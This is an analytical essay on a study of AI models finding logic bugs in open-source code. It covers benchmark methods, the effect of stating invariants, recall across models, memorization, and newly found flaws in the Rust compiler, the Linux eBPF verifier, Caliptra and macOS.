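The tests of Antaeus and ABSENTIA varied the model and the search, but the model always had to work out the violated invariant for itself. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a study in which its researchers asked models to find old logic bugs, stating the violated invariant in some trials and withholding it in others. They also ran one search method with nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025 and Claude Mythos 5.2 from November 2026.

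### Wrong output and no crash

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that nine of the 21 bugs came from SQLite, a database engine that runs inside other programs. Eight came from image-png, a library for PNG images, and four came from compression libraries, three from zstd and one from Brotli. All became public between 2016 and 2026, and the developers had fixed them.

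For example, suppose an image decoder fills in the even-numbered columns of a picture first, and calculates how many there are by halving the width and rounding down. A picture 5 pixels wide has three of these columns (0, 2 and 4), but the decoder fills in only two. It returns a valid picture with a blank column, without crashing or touching memory it shouldn't. This breaks the invariant that the decoder fills in every pixel the file describes.

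The researchers gave the model the old source code without the patch. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and after the run a grader fed them to the old and patched versions. The bug counted as found if any input made the two versions produce different return values or output. In the example, a picture 5 pixels wide would expose the bug, but one 4 pixels wide would not.

This is close to matklad's remedy of comparing a program with a known right answer, except that here the answer comes from the developers' fix. The fix works well for scoring, but nobody has one when searching for a new bug.

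An input that exposes the bug is much better evidence than a verdict of "vulnerable", which a model can reach for the wrong reason. However, the grading did not consider explanations, and the researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the invariant. If a patch also changed unrelated behaviour, an input unrelated to the bug could count as a success. The grading also did not penalise wrong guesses. If each input had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the bug, a model that submitted 1,000 would have a 63% chance of success. Luck probably wasn't a large factor, though, because the method that relies most on trying many inputs did worst.

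### Four ways to look for the bug

In agentic code review, the model selects which parts of the source to read, identifies possible bugs and tests them. On the invented decoder, it might find that the code rounds the width down and then try an odd width.

In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to prove that the code is right and treats any step it can't complete as a possible bug. To prove that the decoder fills in every even-numbered column of a picture w pixels wide, it must show that the loop runs ⌈w/2⌉ times (half of w, rounded up). The code runs it ⌊w/2⌋ times (half of w, rounded down). The two are equal only when w is even, so the proof fails for odd widths, and the model can submit a picture with an odd width as its input.

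"Informal" means that the model writes the argument much as a mathematician would on paper, without the software that checks each step of a formal proof. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had formally proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. An informal proof takes less work, but a mistake in it can hide a bug.

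The other two methods combine the model with conventional tools. In model-assisted fuzzing, the model writes checks and a fuzzer generates the inputs. A fuzzer would soon produce a picture with an odd width, but it would not detect the bug without a check for blank columns.

Symbolic execution runs code on unknowns instead of actual values. It would treat the width as an unknown w, record the conditions on w along each path through the program, and use a solver to check whether any w leads to a violation of the rule. The model has to write that rule as a formula for the solver.

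The researchers tested all four methods with Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. They ran each method three times per bug and counted the bug as found if any run succeeded.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Model-driven symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
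| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The model found the 13 bugs counted for symbolic execution while reading the source code, and the symbolic engine confirmed only two of them. Plain review found seven more, so preparing the code for the engine may have taken effort that the model could have spent reading.

The fuzzing result is weaker evidence about fuzzing in general. matklad's purpose-built fuzzer found a second bug besides its target, but he knew which bug he was looking for and called his argument very weak. SQLite and the compression libraries have also been fuzzed for years, so the logic bugs left in them tend to be ones that fuzzers miss.

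### With and without the rule

Stating the rule raised the number of bugs that review found from 11 to 20, and the number that proofs found from 8 to 21. With the rule, review found at least nine bugs that it had missed without it and lost at most one, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Review found three more bugs than proofs without the rule and one fewer with it, and both of these differences could be due to chance.

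A rough calculation separates inferring a rule from checking it:

recall without the rule = share of bugs whose rule the model infers and checks × recall with the rule

On this reading, Mythos 5 came up with the right rule 55% of the time in review (11/21 divided by 20/21) and 38% of the time in proofs (8/21 divided by 21/21). Once it knew the rule, it almost always found the violation, so inferring the rule is the bottleneck for these bugs.

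That probably overstates how bad the model is at inferring rules, because a stated invariant also narrows down where to look. A database engine has to satisfy thousands of invariants. A model given the rule that a certain kind of query must not return duplicate rows can go straight to the code for that query. Without the hint, it may be able to infer the rule but never check it in the right place. The repository summary in Antaeus gave similar but weaker help, and it worked far better when the model also had the surrounding code.

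The scoring adds to the problem because models got no credit for finding real bugs outside the benchmark. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, reports that the models and methods together found 316 such bugs in the old versions of these projects. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127. Stating the invariant indicated which of the many real bugs would count.

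A third set of trials could separate these effects by giving the model the relevant functions without the rule. Any remaining shortfall would then come mostly from the model's failure to infer the rule.

Counting the best of three runs also makes the scores look higher than a single run would. Without the rule, 11 bugs were found at least once, which means 11 to 33 successes in 63 runs, or a success rate per run of 17% to 52%. With the rule, 20 bugs were found, which means a rate of 32% to 95%. The rule's benefit in a single run could therefore be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

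### When the inferred rule is wrong

The benchmark measures missed bugs but not false alarms, which matter more when a model has to guess the rule. The best figures on false alarms come from Anthropic's earlier agent, which inferred properties of Python libraries and tested them. With Claude Opus 4.1, it produced 984 reports. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues reviewed 50 of these by hand. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and would have reported only 32% to the maintainers. Having the model score its own reports helped a lot, since 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid.

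In one of the invalid reports, the agent tested python-dateutil, a date-handling library, against the apparently safe rule that Easter falls on a Sunday. It found years in which the library's Easter date under the Julian calendar was not a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this behaviour was intended because the calendars differ. Maaz and colleagues concluded that when code makes an implicit assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property to test.

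An agent can apply a correct rule and still misdiagnose the bug. The agent applied the rule that samples from the Wald probability distribution can't be negative, and found that NumPy, a numerical library, returned negative ones. But it proposed the wrong fix. The researchers traced the error to a calculation that lost precision when it subtracted nearly equal numbers.

The December study gives no comparable rate for wrongly inferred rules. Bruce Schneier and David Lie noted on Schneier on Security that models that detect nearly every real bug can also report plausible but nonexistent flaws in correct, patched code. A benchmark that allows 1,000 guesses without penalizing wrong ones can't measure how often this happens.

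### From 1 bug to 15

The comparison across models used agentic code review without the rule. These are the scores for five of the models. Mythos 5's comes from the comparison of methods.

| Model | Bugs found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 21 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 21 | 24% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 11 of 21 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13 of 21 | 62% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 of 21 | 71% |

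Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the bugs and Mythos 5.2 found 15, using the same method and with access to the same files. That difference is far too large to be luck. It is the clearest evidence yet that better models find more logic bugs even without better scaffolds, and strong evidence against the idea that models were already capable enough and lacked only a good search procedure.

The smaller differences between models are less certain. With 21 bugs, the plausible range for Mythos 5.2's true recall is about 50% to 86%, which includes the scores of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.

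The table also doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the improvement. Sonnet 4.5 can already reason at length before it answers, and some of the gain may come from reading more of the repository before giving up, something the unaided agents in the BAC-BENCH tests did badly.

Stating the rule helped more than upgrading the model, at least at the top of the table. Mythos 5 found nine more bugs when given the rule, while upgrading to Mythos 5.2 without the rule added four.

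### What the models remembered

Some of the improvement could come from memorization. The bugs had been public for up to ten years, and newer models have usually trained on more recent data, which can include more of the bug reports and patches. To check, the researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it any source code. Antipov reports that newer models recalled some of the older bugs.

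Memory is unlikely to explain most of the rise. If Mythos 5.2 remembered m of the bugs, and every one of those was among the 15 it found, its recall on the rest would be

(15 − m) / (21 − m)

If Mythos 5.2 remembered 5 of the 15 bugs it found, excluding them leaves 10 of 16, or 63%. Excluding 10 leaves 5 of 11, or 45%. Memory would have to account for nearly all of the 15 to bring Mythos 5.2 down to Sonnet 4.5's level. This calculation may understate the model's ability, since it might have found some of the remembered bugs anyway.

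But asking a model about a bug without showing it the code may not reveal everything it memorized, because the source code could prompt recall that the question alone doesn't.

Memorization also complicates the comparison between scores with and without the stated invariant. A model that has memorized a bug doesn't need the invariant stated, so memorization raises the score without it and makes inferring the invariant look easier than it is. Stating the invariant could also help the model recall the bug, which would raise the other score, so the net effect on the comparison is unclear.

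The new bugs avoid this problem, because nobody had published them.

### A compiler that accepts the wrong program

Anthropic's researchers also applied the proof method to current software, and Claude found several dozen violations of type safety in the compiler for Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. Hellerstein describes this kind of design as raising the floor beneath every program, because the compiler rejects code that could break a universal rule such as memory safety.

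Rust keeps its promise through a part of the compiler called the borrow checker. Each value has one owner, other code can borrow a reference to it, and the checker rejects any program in which a reference could outlive the value. Programmers can opt out in blocks marked `unsafe`. Everywhere else, if the compiler accepts a program P, then P should never use freed memory:

accepts(P) implies safe(P)

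A compiler has a soundness bug when there is a program P for which accepts(P) is true and safe(P) is false. The compiler accepts the unsafe program without crashing or corrupting its own memory, and the damage appears when someone runs the program.

Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, describes one example of only five lines. In outline, it does this:

```text
grid = a two-dimensional array that holds a boxed integer
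ref  = a mutable reference to grid[0][ index ]
       where working out index moves grid[0] away and destroys it
read the integer through ref
```

A boxed integer is stored in its own block of memory, which the program frees when it destroys the box. The program starts to take a reference to an element of `grid[0]`, but must first compute the second index. Computing it destroys `grid[0]` and frees the integer, so the completed reference points to freed memory. The borrow checker should have rejected this, but it didn't connect the move with the borrow.

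Developers traced the flaw to April 2019, when Rust switched on a new version of the borrow checker's rules. It was still open on December 3, along with about 178 similar issues. Anthropic calls these findings bugs rather than vulnerabilities in the traditional sense, since an attacker can't do anything with the compiler alone. The danger is that someone writes unsafe code that looks safe.

This bug ends in a use-after-free, like the ksmbd logoff flaw that o3 found. o3 had to find code that used freed memory, whereas Claude had to find a gap in the rules that are meant to make such code impossible, which takes reasoning much closer to that needed for finding logic bugs. But Claude had a stated invariant to check, because Rust's designers have published the rule. Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs and reports invalid memory use, served as an oracle and confirmed the violation.

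People still did some of the checking. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, said he isn't a Rust expert and had Rust developers verify the example before he filed it. He was holding back other candidates until someone checked them, to avoid flooding the project with poor reports.

### More than 100 holes in a gatekeeper

The largest group of new bugs was in Linux's eBPF verifier. eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, and the verifier first checks each one and rejects any that could misuse memory. The verifier is meant to provide the same kind of guarantee as the Rust compiler, and Claude used proofs to find more than 100 cases in which that guarantee could fail.

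One of them, CVE-2026-98041, let a local user gain higher privileges. The verifier contained a rule that a pointer known to be valid never equals zero. That is true of the whole 64-bit address, but the verifier also applied the rule to comparisons of only the lower 32 bits. The address 2³², for example, isn't zero, but its lower 32 bits are all zero. A program could therefore take a branch that the verifier had ruled out and read memory that it should not have been able to reach. The mistake dated from 2020.

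Kernel developers have been releasing fixes for the reported bugs in recent months. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline* (2026), a digest of kernel changes, describes a batch of verifier fixes from early September, including some for wrong predictions about 32-bit jumps. The digest doesn't list who found these bugs, so it's unclear whether Claude reported any of them.

An error like this is hard to see because the rule about pointers is correct and the code that applies it is correct for 64-bit comparisons. The error appears only when the two are combined. A proof is a good way to find it because the model has to justify each use of the rule separately.

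### Changing something after the check

Agentic code review found the other two flaws. Caliptra is an open-source hardware module that checks a chip's firmware (its built-in software) before the chip runs it. CVE-2026-11835 let an attacker who controlled another component of the chip replace the firmware after Caliptra checked it but before it loaded, so unchecked firmware could run.

The macOS flaw, CVE-2026-43783, is the closest of the new findings to an authorization vulnerability. DesktopServicesHelper carries out tasks for Finder, the Mac's file browser, with full administrator rights. Any local user could exploit it to change the ownership of system files and then take control of the machine. Apple's newer hardware protections against memory errors don't stop the attack, because it doesn't need one.

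The helper acted on a system file r for an ordinary user u although permitted(u, r) was false, so this was a real authorization failure in widely used software. Apple attributed it to a race condition, however, which suggests that the fault was in the timing rather than the access rule.

Neither rule was hard to guess. Every operating system with user accounts stops ordinary users from taking over system files, and a module built to verify firmware should run only the firmware it verified. MITRE's catalogue also has its own entry for the pattern of checking one thing and then using another.

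### Published formats and private permissions

The 21 benchmark bugs have a similar limitation. PNG, zstd and Brotli all have public standards. SQLite has detailed documentation, and other databases run much the same queries. A model can learn how a PNG decoder should behave from the standard or from dozens of other decoders. These rules fall between Hellerstein's two kinds because they apply to every program that handles the format, but not to all programs.

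The rule that only the owner may read an invoice has no such source. Libraries like these generally have no customers, roles or records that belong to someone, so the benchmark barely tests authorization. If Mythos 5 failed to infer or check about half of the rules when many of them were public, it might do worse on unwritten rules known only inside a company. It could also do better, because an ownership rule is often simpler than the details of a compression format, and the model may be able to infer it from neighbouring routes.

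Easier proofs won't remove this difficulty. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification services, argue that as proofs get easier, specifying what to prove becomes the bottleneck. A proof that the invoice route returns exactly the invoice with the requested number would succeed, but the route would still leak strangers' invoices.

The study also has no pattern-rich control group, such as injection or memory flaws of similar difficulty, so nobody can calculate the gap. Recall on logic bugs rose by 67 percentage points between Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5.2. The gap would have failed to narrow only if recall on a control group had risen by at least as much, which is possible only if Sonnet 4.5 had started at 33% or lower. It would probably have started higher on easy injection tests, but 33% or lower is quite plausible on memory bugs as hard as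 these logic bugs.

Anthropic also chose the bugs and tested its own models, which it has an interest in presenting as capable. The automatic grader leaves little room for generous scoring, but the choice of bugs also affects the results. Seventeen of the 21 came from two projects, and each had to produce a visible difference when triggered by the right input.

Authorization flaws could meet that last condition. For example, if a user requests a stranger's invoice, the old version of an application returns it and the repaired version returns an error, so the same grader would work if it logged in with two accounts. BAC-BENCH already has 30 such flaws with their repaired versions. Running Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5.2 on them, with and without a sentence stating who may read what, would directly test whether the models can infer a private rule.
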